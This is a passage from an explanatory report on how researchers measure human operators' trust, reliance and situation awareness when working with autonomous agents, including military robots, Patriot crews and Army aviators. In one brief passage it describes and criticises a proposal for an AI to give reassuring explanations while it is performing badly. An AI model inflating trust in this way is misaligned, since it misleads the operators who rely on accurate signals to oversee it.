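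Another item covers suspicion of the system's "intent, action, or output", which are three different things. The last item is about familiarity, but an operator can be very familiar with a vehicle because she has often had to free it when it got stuck. Wright and colleagues found that this item fitted the scale worst and suggest rewording or removing it. "Dependable" and "reliable" correlate at 0.90, so the second adds almost no information.

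Researchers often reword trust questionnaires to suit their own study. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check whether the scale still works. Some respondents barely read the items. Wright and colleagues discarded 101 of 604 questionnaires, partly because people had given the same answer to every item, contradicted themselves or finished in under six seconds.

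### Schaefer's percentages

Kristin Schaefer developed the Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction in her 2013 doctoral dissertation. She started with more than 150 items, reduced them with the help of experts, and validated the resulting scale in the last two of her six experiments. People can complete it before and after working with a robot, so researchers can measure how their trust changes.

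Respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, act consistently, have errors or warn people of risks. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) found a test of validity in the published account, but no factor analysis or measure of reliability. It also notes that Schaefer reports a 14-item short version but identifies only 11 of the items.

The average percentage is hard to compare with a robot's record because it covers much more than success. Some items concern how often the robot will be friendly, pleasant, lifelike or conscious, and whether it can tell friend from foe. Suppose a supply vehicle succeeds 90 per cent of the time and an operator knows this exactly. If she answers 0 to those five items and the equivalent of 90 to the other 35, her trust score is 79 per cent. She would appear to undertrust the vehicle by 11 points, but the whole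 gap comes from her answers to those five items.

### TOAST and what people did

Heather Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses published the Trust of Automated Systems Test in 2020. Four of its nine items cover understanding, such as whether users know what the system should do and how it carries out tasks. The other five cover performance, such as whether the system helps users achieve their goals. The researchers found these two factors in both a military-affiliated and a civilian sample, and the factors predicted scores on related questionnaires.

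The understanding items measure whether people think they understand the system, so an operator who wrongly believes that the vehicle works in fog can still give herself the highest score. An operator who knows that it fails in fog should also score high on these items, which raises her overall trust score even though her knowledge gives her a reason to trust the vehicle less. All nine items are also worded so that agreement means more trust. Somebody who answers 6 to every item scores 6 on TOAST but only 4.3 on the Jian scale, where the reversed items offset most of the effect of agreeing with everything.

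*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) tested whether TOAST scores match behaviour. The study recruited 294 people online to sort boxes of bullets, meant for soldiers, from boxes of empty casings, meant for a warehouse. An automated assistant called Helper was right 90 per cent of the time for half the participants and 60 per cent for the rest. Participants first decided box by box whether to let Helper sort or to do it themselves. They then made the choice for four boxes at a time, with error penalties ranging from 1 to 100 points. They filled in TOAST before training, after the single boxes and after the blocks of four.

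The final scores had almost no correlation with reliance (−0.03). Porter and Fealing suggest that the random order of the penalties may have obscured a relationship. They measured reliance as the rate at which participants switched to manual sorting as the penalty rose. This may be a bigger problem, because the rate would be zero both for someone who always used Helper and for someone who never did. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that TOAST predicts reliance, but it is not strong evidence against it.

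Giving the questionnaire three times showed changes in trust that a single score at the end would have missed. After the single boxes, trust had fallen among people with the worse Helper and had barely changed among people with the better one. After the blocks, it fell in both groups, although Helper was as accurate as before. People may have lost trust this second time because the penalties were higher or because they could no longer decide about each box.

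Researchers typically give the Jian scale only at the end of a task or block, because answering its twelve items interrupts the work. An operator who distrusted the vehicle in fog but regained her confidence when the fog lifted may then give the same answers as one whose trust never changed. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* proposes a shorter version with three items, covering confidence in the system, its reliability, and whether one can trust it. In two studies with 362 people, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones, as the full scale did. Its alpha of 0.97 implies that the three items correlate at about 0.92, so they are nearly redundant. That is acceptable for tracking trust over time, though answering even three items after every route would be a nuisance on a busy mission.

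Army researchers now sometimes combine questionnaires with other evidence. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) gave the TOAST questionnaire to 24 Army aviators and also recorded how much they relied on the automation and how long they looked at it.

### A survey for soldiers with armed robots

None of these scales has items about covering fire. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025) set out to write a survey for soldiers who use autonomous weapons, as part of the Pentagon's work on calibrated trust. They argued that the existing scales were based mainly on answers from civilians, or from young service members with little operational experience, and that combat might change what trust involves.

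A major and a sergeant first class with experience across several military schools advised on the survey. Soldiers indicated whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier who looks out for them, for actions where a mistake could kill someone. These actions included staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire, covering a flank and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Soldiers answered with ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false choices and short explanations.

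In all, 114 soldiers took part in six kinds of event:

- In a table-top exercise, 13 soldiers under a retired general planned two missions, each with no robots, with the robots expected by 2030, and with the larger set expected by 2040. The last included eight armed four-legged robots and ten lethal uncrewed aircraft.
- At a demonstration, ten soldiers with long experience of such systems handled four types of uncrewed aircraft, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures.
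- In a virtual environment, 26 soldiers used an armed aircraft and a four-legged robot while researchers measured their performance and reliance.
- In force-on-force exercises, 18 soldiers used new systems by day and night over three weeks, with simulated munitions. Eleven of them rated their trust before and after training, and again after platoon and company missions.
- At an engineering event, 23 soldiers used a four-legged robot and AI planning software on a shared network.
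- At live-fire events, 18 soldiers dropped training rounds from aircraft until all three aircraft had broken. Six others trained with an armed four-legged robot, which malfunctioned before most of the planned shooting.

Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis on survey answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercises and the engineering event, and found four factors. One concerned whether the machine functioned and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust with negative loadings. The team concluded that the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suspected that a few confusing or double-barrelled questions were part of the reason.

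A double-barrelled question combines two questions but allows only one answer. For example, a soldier rating the invented item "The robot follows the plan and avoids hitting friendly troops" cannot answer accurately if they believe only the first half. If opinions on the two halves are unrelated, and half the soldiers answer about the plan while the other half answer about friendly fire, the item will correlate at about 0.5 with each opinion. In a factor analysis, it will load moderately on both factors, and half of its variation will look like noise. Several such items can make two distinct factors look like one, or produce an extra factor that reflects how soldiers read the questions.

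The small sample may be a cause, along with bad questions. The three events involved 67 soldiers, enough for only six items under the HRI Scale Database's checklist, which calls for ten people per item. The soldiers were also rating different machines in different settings, so some of the factors may reflect differences between an aircraft and a planning program. The negative loadings are less odd than they look, because if every question in a group loads negatively, an analyst can reverse all the signs without changing the fit. It is more troubling that the questions about trust formed a separate group from those about whether the machine works and whether it is dangerous.

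Lee (2025) is developing another way to tailor questions to the task, a measure called responsivity that test engineers could use to quickly assess how well an AI system supports people in a particular task. In a pilot, questions that referred to the specific machine and task gave results that were easier to interpret, although some participants seemed to have copied and pasted their answers.

### The missing common unit

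Even a perfect trust scale could not show by itself whether an operator's trust is calibrated. A researcher has to convert the score before comparing it with the system's reliability, and the questionnaire provides no basis for choosing a conversion. Suppose an operator gives the supply vehicle an average of 5 out of 7, and 70 per cent of its routes are passable. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71 per cent, and by that measure she trusts the vehicle slightly too much. But the lowest possible score is 1, so the researcher could instead count the steps from the bottom of the scale to her score. She is four steps up out of six, or 67 per cent, and by that measure she trusts it slightly too little.

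Trust scores can still show whether trust moves in the right direction. If an operator's score falls from 6 to 5 when fog cuts a vehicle's success rate from 90 to 60 per cent, she has noticed something relevant. But that fall might be too small, too large or exactly right for the change in success rate.

A researcher can avoid the problem by asking the operator how many of the next ten routes in fog will be passable. If she answers nine and the true figure is six, she has overestimated by three. Her answer is only a forecast, though, and she might still feel uneasy about sending the vehicle.

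## Measuring trust by what operators do

Whether an operator sends a vehicle into fog is much easier to observe than how uneasy she feels about it. A control station can log every route she accepts, changes or ignores, without interrupting her. But trust is only one of several things that could explain each response.

### Six signs of trust and distrust

Researchers mostly rely on the following signs.

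| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting advice | Trust | She would have chosen the same plan anyway, or has no time to find a better one |
| Leaving a task to the agent | Trust | She is busy elsewhere, or has forgotten the task |
| Checking the raw data | Distrust | She is bored, or a procedure requires the check |
| Deciding quickly | Trust | She has a deadline |
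| Overriding the agent | Distrust | She knows something the agent does not |
| Looking at the agent's display | Distrust, because she is monitoring it | The display has a lot on it to read |

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) points out that operators dislike switching between manual and automatic control. An override therefore suggests distrust strong enough to overcome that reluctance, but an operator who never overrides may still have doubts. Infrequent checking may not indicate trust either, because people check less when checking takes time. Some experimenters impose a time penalty, such as 30 seconds, for each check.

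Response times are hard to interpret as a measure of trust because their meaning depends on which response the experimenter times. An operator who trusts a route planner accepts its routes quickly, but she may react slowly when the vehicle goes wrong because she was not watching. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on reaction times as mixed.

Handing a task to an agent is stronger evidence of trust than letting the agent continue with it, because an operator who switches on the planner for a job she could do herself has made a choice, while one who never takes the job back may not have thought about it. Some researchers call acting on an agent's advice or alarms "compliance" and use "reliance" only for not intervening when the agent gives no advice or alarms.

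Researchers can test whether advice changed a decision by asking people for an answer before showing the advice, then counting how often they switch. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had people decide in more than one step. But people who have committed to an answer may treat advice differently, and a Patriot crew with a minute to decide would not work this way.

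### Telling right advice from wrong advice

An operator who accepts 85 of 100 recommendations may be relying on the agent just as she should or far too much, depending on which 15 she rejects. Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | Hit | False acceptance (misuse) |
| She rejects it | Miss (disuse) | Correct rejection |

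Many studies do not record all four. Raees and Papangelis excluded several from their review for measuring only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or switching.

Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate *H* is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the false-acceptance rate *F* is the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell signals from noise, combines these rates into two further measures:

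*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so *z*(0.5) = 0. About 84 per cent lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so *z*(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, *z*(0.16) is about −1.

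The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones, and the right ones look sounder on average. She accepts any recommendation that looks sounder than some cut-off. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves and measures how well she can tell right advice from wrong. Bias, *c*, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. If *c* is negative, her cut-off is low and she tends to accept.

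Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and an operator sees them on either a plain display or a richer one.

| | Plain display | Richer display |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 73 |
| Wrong plans accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Accuracy of use | 76% | 81% |
| *H* | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| *F* | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| *z*(*F*) | −0.25 | 0.25 |
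| *d′* | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| *c* | −0.29 | −0.80 |

The richer display raises the operator's accuracy by five points, but her sensitivity, her ability to tell right plans from wrong ones, stays the same. She accepts more plans of both kinds, including four more wrong ones, and her accuracy rises because most of the plans are right.

The richer display might still be worth having. It leads her to reject nine fewer right plans, so it does more good than harm unless accepting a wrong plan is more than 2.25 (9/4) times as bad as rejecting a right one. In a search for a missing boat, the two errors might be about equally bad. In air defence, where a wrong acceptance may kill a friendly pilot and a wrong rejection may let a missile through, somebody has to weigh the two errors before calling either display better.

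*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to advice from AI, finds that a bias towards accepting improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and that a neutral bias is best when they are about equally accurate. But judging operators by accuracy alone can favour a very low cut-off for accepting plans. With the sensitivity in the example, the operator could get at most about 82 per cent of her decisions right, by accepting 77 of the 80 right plans and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Accepting every plan would give her 80 per cent, more than she achieved with the plain display.

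Higher sensitivity does not guarantee that she catches more errors. If the richer display had raised *H* to 0.91 and left *F* at 0.40, *d′* would have risen to 1.6, but she would have accepted just as many wrong plans. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a fuller display similarly raised hit rates and sensitivity but not the rate of correct rejections. Judging whether a display prevents misuse therefore requires looking at *F* itself.

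Wrong advice is usually scarce, as in the army's route test, so *F* is also hard to estimate. Suppose an operator sees 20 wrong plans with each display and has an even chance of accepting each one. The number she accepts would differ between the displays by four or more about a quarter of the time, even though the display made no difference. If she rejects all 20, *F* is 0, *z*(0) is minus infinity and *d′* has no finite value. The 2024 study used a standard correction, which replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of trials. This gives an *F* of 0.025 with 20 wrong plans and 0.0025 with 200, so a perfect record produces a higher *d′* in a longer test.

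These measures also require knowing which advice was right and, for a supervisor on the loop, a rule for counting cases where she does not intervene. If she lets a wrong action go ahead, researchers can count it as a false acceptance, but she may never have looked at it. A gaze record would help separate wrong actions she examined and approved from those she missed.

### Why reliance is not trust

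Even with all four outcomes recorded, reliance remains a poor measure of how much an operator trusts an agent. Besides confidence in her own skill, several things change what she does:

- **Workload and time pressure.** A busy or hurried operator may accept advice because she has no chance to question it.
- **Orders.** When the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire in 2003, their crews stopped relying on the system whatever they thought of it.
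- **Curiosity.** *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists exploring what a system can do among the reasons for relying on it, along with saving time and avoiding risk.

Risk affects reliance less predictably. Kohn and colleagues report that people rely more on themselves when risk is high. But Pearson (2016) cites an experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people relied more on automation at higher risk. Pearson warns that the experiment had only 40 participants and that its human adviser may have been inconsistent. An operator might reasonably react either way, depending on whether she thinks she or the machine is more likely to make a serious mistake.

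Harder tasks can make people rely on automation more while trusting it less. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people rely on it more because they feel they need help. The automation also makes more errors on harder tasks, and people trust it less if they notice. Some keep relying on it when they would do better alone, which Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver".

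Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust affects an operator's dependence on a machine only when the operator clearly has a choice and runs some risk by depending on it. If so, what operators do in a laboratory task with nothing at stake, or in an emergency with no alternative to the machine, will be a poor measure of their trust.

Army aviators provide some of the most relevant evidence that operators' reliance on automation does not always match their trust in it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 aviators do four tasks at once on a simulator. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. After each of four five-minute trials, they filled in the Jian trust scale.

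The aviators' trust scores did not predict whether they switched the automation on unprompted, whether they followed prompts, or how long they left it running. The type of task mattered much more. Aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported higher workload.

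With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. The scale also gave one score per trial for automation that did four jobs, so it could not separate trust in the tracking from trust in the communications. But the aviators' behaviour was not well calibrated either, since they used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable.

In a larger online experiment, people's reliance on an automated aid changed with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not detectably change. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people whether images with a 51 to 49 split contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants answered, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliable for one group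 and got worse by the same amount for the other. Among the 80 people analysed, the share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. The difference between the trends was clear, although neither trend was significant by itself. Trust was rated every ten trials and showed no detectable change in either group.

Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. But the rate at which participants switch to the aid's answer can rise even if they never notice that the aid has improved. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. When she and the aid disagree, she switches in 60 per cent of the cases where she was wrong, because she tends to feel unsure then, and in 40 per cent of those where she was right. If the aid is 50 per cent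 reliable, she is wrong in 30 per cent of their disagreements and switches 46 per cent of the time. If it is 90 per cent reliable, she is wrong in 79 per cent of them and switches 56 per cent of the time, although her habits and her opinion of the aid are the same. Reporting the switching rate separately for right and wrong advice would show whether this had happened.

Trust and behaviour sometimes change together. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator that mostly drove itself while they watched videos. The first drive was in sunshine, and the next had heavy rain, small swerves and a threat to half the participants' pay. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 out of 7, manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time spent looking at the videos fell from 42 to 27 per cent. However, the swerves made the automation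 look worse, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of poor driving.

On a later drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust dropped immediately and was still recovering after they had returned to their usual amount of monitoring. Someone tracking only their eyes would have concluded that trust recovered sooner than it did.

These results are compatible with the low average correlation between trust and dependence that Patton and Wickens found. A large, visible change in the machine or the weather can shift trust and dependence together, but the rest of the time differences in workload or task obscure the relationship.

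### Heart, pupil and brain

Two operators may accept the same route, one confidently and the other with misgivings. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* gives this as a reason for measuring bodily responses as well as decisions.

Sweating and heart rate mostly reflect arousal, effort and stress. Researchers use them to measure trust on the theory that a trusted partner makes work less stressful. But danger also causes stress, so a crew that believes a missile is coming will be stressed even if it trusts its radar. Kohn and colleagues report that sweating has varied with trust in some experiments, but that variation in the time between heartbeats has had limited success as a measure of trust in automation. Ranes and colleagues also recorded heart activity and pupils, but as signs of workload and perceived risk.

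Brain measures can be more specific. Electrodes on the scalp pick up characteristic responses when a person watches a machine make an error, and *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* describes research linking two of these responses to trust. Brain scans have also identified activity associated with a tendency to comply with automation. Researchers have checked brain signals against known machine errors and behaviour as well as ratings. But a response to an error may partly reflect surprise, so an operator who expects the vehicle to fail in fog may show little response when it does. Someone who saw only her brain signals might mistake this for indifference.

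### Estimating trust from moment to moment

Because questionnaires can miss rapid changes in trust, researchers have begun to build models that update an estimate of trust during the task. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* uses electrical signals from the brain. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* combines body signals with gaze and button clicks to estimate the trust of operators who supervise an agent instead of approving each action.

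A simpler model updates trust only when an event occurs. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted one to 51 people supervising a robot, using the robot's status updates and the supervisors' interventions. The model is "switched", meaning its equation changes with circumstances, so trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. About 59 per cent of participants were classed as ambivalent, 33 per cent as pessimistic and 8 per cent as optimistic.

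An invented model shows why these patterns matter. After each success, trust moves a tenth of the way from its current value to 1, and after each failure it moves a tenth of the way to 0. If the robot succeeds nine times in ten, trust settles around 0.9, which matches its record. Now let a pessimistic supervisor move four tenths of the way to 0 after each failure. Her trust settles where the average gains and losses balance:

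0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − *T*) = 0.1 × 0.4 × *T*,

which gives *T* ≈ 0.69. She has seen the same record as her colleague, but more experience with the robot will not close the gap.

A model of this kind assumes that the supervisor notices each update. If she misses a failure report because she is steering another vehicle, the model lowers its estimate of her trust even though her trust has not changed. The 2025 study's team plans to have the robot use such estimates to adjust its behaviour and guide the supervisor's trust to an appropriate level. In this case, the robot might try to repair trust it had never lost.

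Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, treat reliance as trust, so they do not need to estimate an attitude. They measure miscalibration as the reward a team has lost by not making the best decision each time. If the best decisions in a series would have earned 100 points and the team earned 85, its miscalibration is 15 points.

Their method also produces advice before each decision. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which choice works best in which circumstances, uses the situation and everyone's opinions to estimate the best choice. It then marks each opinion that agrees with its estimate as one to trust. On data from three earlier studies, participants would have earned 10 to 38 per cent more reward if they had followed this advice. Henrique and Santos have not yet tested whether people would follow it. Operators would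 also have to decide how far to trust the advice itself.

The method works only if someone can score each decision afterwards. When an operator rejects a search plan, she may never learn whether it would have found the boat. An operator can also score badly through bad luck. If the reward is finding the boat, an operator who rightly accepts a plan with an 84 per cent chance of success will look miscalibrated in the 16 per cent of searches that fail.

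In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose estimating trust from signs of workload, stress and emotion, and adapting an agent's explanations to that estimate. They have not tested the proposal. It assumes that stress indicates low trust in the agent, but in an emergency the stress may come from the emergency itself. Some of its rules aim to increase trust rather than calibrate it better. For example, when the AI is performing badly, one option is to give a reassuring explanation to help trust recover, even though the operator has good reason to trust the AI less.

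## Measuring awareness of an agent that acts: methods and experiments

An operator can accept an agent's plans and feel confident about them without knowing what the agent is doing. Transparent displays are meant to provide that knowledge, so testing one requires measuring what the operator knows while she works.

### Freezing the task, asking during it and asking afterwards

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley published in 1988. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screen, and asks her a few factual questions about the situation. Software then compares her answers with the true state of the simulation. The questions usually cover all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection.

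The experimenter blanks the screen so that the operator cannot look up the answers. This puts an operator who uses the display well at a slight disadvantage, because she may not remember an aircraft's fuel level if she knows where to find it.

Other methods leave the task running. With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator says when she is ready for a question, and researchers record whether she answers correctly and how quickly. But if she puts off questions until she is less busy, SPAM will mostly measure her awareness during quiet periods.

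The third approach is to ask people to rate their own awareness. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they could supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The usual score is

understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose an operator rates her understanding and her supply of attention at 5 out of 7 on two missions, but rates demand at 3 on the quiet mission and 6 on the busy one. Her score drops from 7 to 4, although her understanding rating is the same for both.

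*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which brings together 14 systematic reviews, suggests SAGAT as current best practice. SAGAT detected the difference that researchers expected in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, while SPAM's rate was 64 per cent. None of 11 studies found that SAGAT's freezes harmed performance or raised workload, whereas 6 of 15 found that SPAM did. Much of this evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT. The detection rates also depend on the researchers' expectations being correct, and studies that find no difference are less likely to be published.

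### Questions about an agent

Most SAGAT questions were written for situations without an autonomous agent, so researchers have to adapt them. For the search for a missing boat, the questions might look like this:

| SAT level | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: plans and actions | Which sector is the aircraft going to search? | The northern one |
| 2: reasoning | Why did the planner send the aircraft there and not the vessel? | The boat is probably there, and the camera works better than the radar in clear air |
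| 3: predictions | What does the planner expect to happen to the camera's success rate in fog? | It falls from 90 to 30 per cent |

An operator could answer all three questions by remembering what was on the screen. The most direct way to test whether she is aware of the agent's intentions is to ask "What will the agent do next?", because the next action shows the intention and the experimenter can check her answer by letting the simulation continue. A question about the agent's reasons is harder to score, because the answer key is usually the explanation on the display, which may not give the actual reason for the choice.

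Asking the operator what the agent will do next works only if the experimenter freezes the task when the answer is not obvious. If the aircraft is almost out of fuel, anyone can predict that it will turn back. A better moment is one where two actions are plausible, or where the agent is about to do something the operator would not do herself. Offering more than two answers also helps. If an operator gets 70 per cent of two-choice questions right and guesses whenever she does not know, she knew the answer only 40 per cent of the time, because 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. With four choices, the same score means she knew it 60 per cent of the time.

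*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) notes that a SAGAT-like test could measure how well people understand an AI system, but that it is unclear how to test their understanding of something abstract, such as the reward function that defines the system's goals. Asking operators to predict the agent's behavior in several different situations would test this indirectly. For example, an operator who knows that the planner prioritizes speed over saving fuel should be able to say which route it will choose when the two conflict.

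Questions about the agent also differ from questions about its surroundings, and the right answers can conflict. If someone had frozen the action on the night of the Tornado shootdown and asked the Patriot crew how the system classified the approaching track, they would have correctly answered that it was classified as an anti-radiation missile. If then asked what the track really was, they would have answered wrongly, because the system's classification had misled them. An experimenter who asks only about the agent will miss this kind of failure, as well as any loss of awareness of the surroundings caused by spending more time looking at the agent's display.

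### Why ratings and answers disagree

People often misjudge their own awareness because they cannot count what they have missed. If an operator misses a change in the aircraft's plan while steering another vehicle, she has no reason to lower her rating. An operator who notices the change, and also sees that two sensors disagree, may give herself a lower rating because she is better informed.

Ratings given after a task also depend on how it went. Someone who found the boat by luck may decide that she understood the situation throughout. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies that compared SART with factual questions found no significant correlation, and one explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

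Confidence is still worth measuring, as long as researchers do not treat it as awareness, because an operator who knows she can't predict the agent can check what it will do, while one who is confidently wrong will not. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) had 60 participants monitor a robot while looking for threats, and measured both their awareness of the robot and their confidence in that awareness.

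### The robot mule

The robot in that experiment was the infantry squad's simulated mule. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) had already tested the same four kinds of display in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*. The first showed basic information, the second added reasons, the third predictions, and the fourth uncertainty. The simulation paused when the robot met an obstacle and reacted to it, and participants answered questions about the robot's status, reasons and predicted outcomes.

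The display did not affect how well participants answered questions about the robot's status. Participants understood the robot's reasons best when the display included predictions, significantly better than when it showed reasons without predictions. They also projected outcomes better with predictions than with either of the simpler displays. Adding uncertainty information brought no further improvement. Workload ratings did not differ between displays, and trust was highest when the display included predictions.

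Oddly, adding reasons did not by itself detectably improve people's understanding of the reasons. Perhaps the icon for the robot's motive meant little until participants could also see what the robot expected to gain or lose. The display's effect on comprehension was modest in any case, and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports it as η² = .061, or about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. That paper describes the 2017 experiment, whose results follow the same pattern as those of 2016, so the two papers may not be independent confirmations.

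Bhaskara interprets the result for uncertainty as support for the view that too much information can overwhelm an operator, but scores with the fullest display were not significantly lower than with the others. The questions concerned status, reasons and outcomes, so someone who had learned from the display that the robot was unsure where a hazard lay would have had little chance to show it. A question such as "How sure is the robot about the position of the hazard?" would have been a fairer test.

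Pausing at obstacles had a drawback too, because participants could learn when to expect questions and check the display just beforehand. This should have affected all four displays alike, but the scores probably overstate how much people would know at an arbitrary moment.

### When awareness costs performance

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. But operators have to spend time reading a display to gain awareness from it.

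In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied explanations of a software robot's decisions in a Minecraft task. A person builds a house while the robot gathers and crafts materials, choosing its actions with small decision trees. In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded or simulated play with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the robot's status, or with the whole decision tree on screen and the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes the game stopped for SAGAT questions about the robot's current action, the features it considered when deciding, its next action, and what it would do if the inputs were different.

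Explanations did not help people perceive what was happening, which they could already see from the robot's view of the game, but they did help at the higher levels of awareness. In a second experiment, people played alongside the robot. Novices did better with explanations, although the more complex ones could overload them, and experts did worse with explanations.

Paleja and colleagues conclude that paying attention to explanations hindered experts more than understanding the robot helped them. That is plausible, but they measured awareness and team performance in separate experiments, because freezing the game would have disrupted the teamwork. They therefore cannot show that the experts who slowed down had learned anything about the robot.

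### Ship navigators

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency. The levels differed in what the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

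*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes the experiment, describes how the team chose that information. They first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor would need to know, then developed the interface in workshops with five.

More transparent displays improved the navigators' awareness without raising their mental workload. Heavy traffic generally reduced awareness, but transparency cancelled this effect for comprehension, so navigators with the more transparent displays understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. This is useful because supervisors most need help when the situation is complicated.

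Navigators took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about using such displays where time is critical. Navigators often have minutes to think, whereas the Patriot crews had about one minute. The navigators' task in the experiment was to interpret the system, so the results do not show how much of the display they would have read if they had also had other work to do.

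### Army aviators with four jobs at once

Vogl and colleagues tested a transparent display on people who had a great deal of other work to do. Their participants were 24 rated Army aviators, 23 men and one woman, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, each aviator had to:

- press a button when one of four lights came on, within five seconds
- listen for a call sign on the radio and set the channel and frequency as instructed
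- use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target
- run pumps to hold two fuel tanks near a set level, while pumps occasionally failed.

Software could take over any of these tasks. It estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of tasks under way, and used two thresholds to decide when she had too much or too little to do. Its target performance level was 85 per cent for tracking and 80 per cent for the other tasks, which was about as good as a novice or slightly better, so handing everything over was not always wise.

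The experiment crossed two factors: display transparency and whether handoffs were voluntary or forced. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviator adjust some of the software's decision rules. The opaque display showed only the switches for turning automation on and off. In voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest giving a job to the software, or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In forced handoffs, the software moved jobs back and forth and the aviator could not intervene.

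Each aviator worked for ten minutes in all four conditions, in a counterbalanced order. The screen froze for SAGAT questions during the task, and every 30 seconds the aviators rated their workload from 1 to 10. After each block they completed SART, the TOAST trust questionnaire and the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The researchers also recorded heart activity, pupil size, gaze and performance.

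Vogl and colleagues combined dozens of measures into composites for workload, awareness and trust to avoid testing each measure separately. The table gives the main results, where η² is the share of variation associated with a factor after removing stable differences between aviators.

| Composite | Display | Handoff | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | *p* = .002, η² = .35 | *p* = .205, η² = .07 | *p* = .006, η² = .29 |
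| Awareness | *p* = .005, η² = .29 | *p* < .001, η² = .58 | *p* = .012, η² = .24 |
| Trust | *p* = .098, η² = .11 | *p* = .002, η² = .34 | *p* = .131, η² = .10 |

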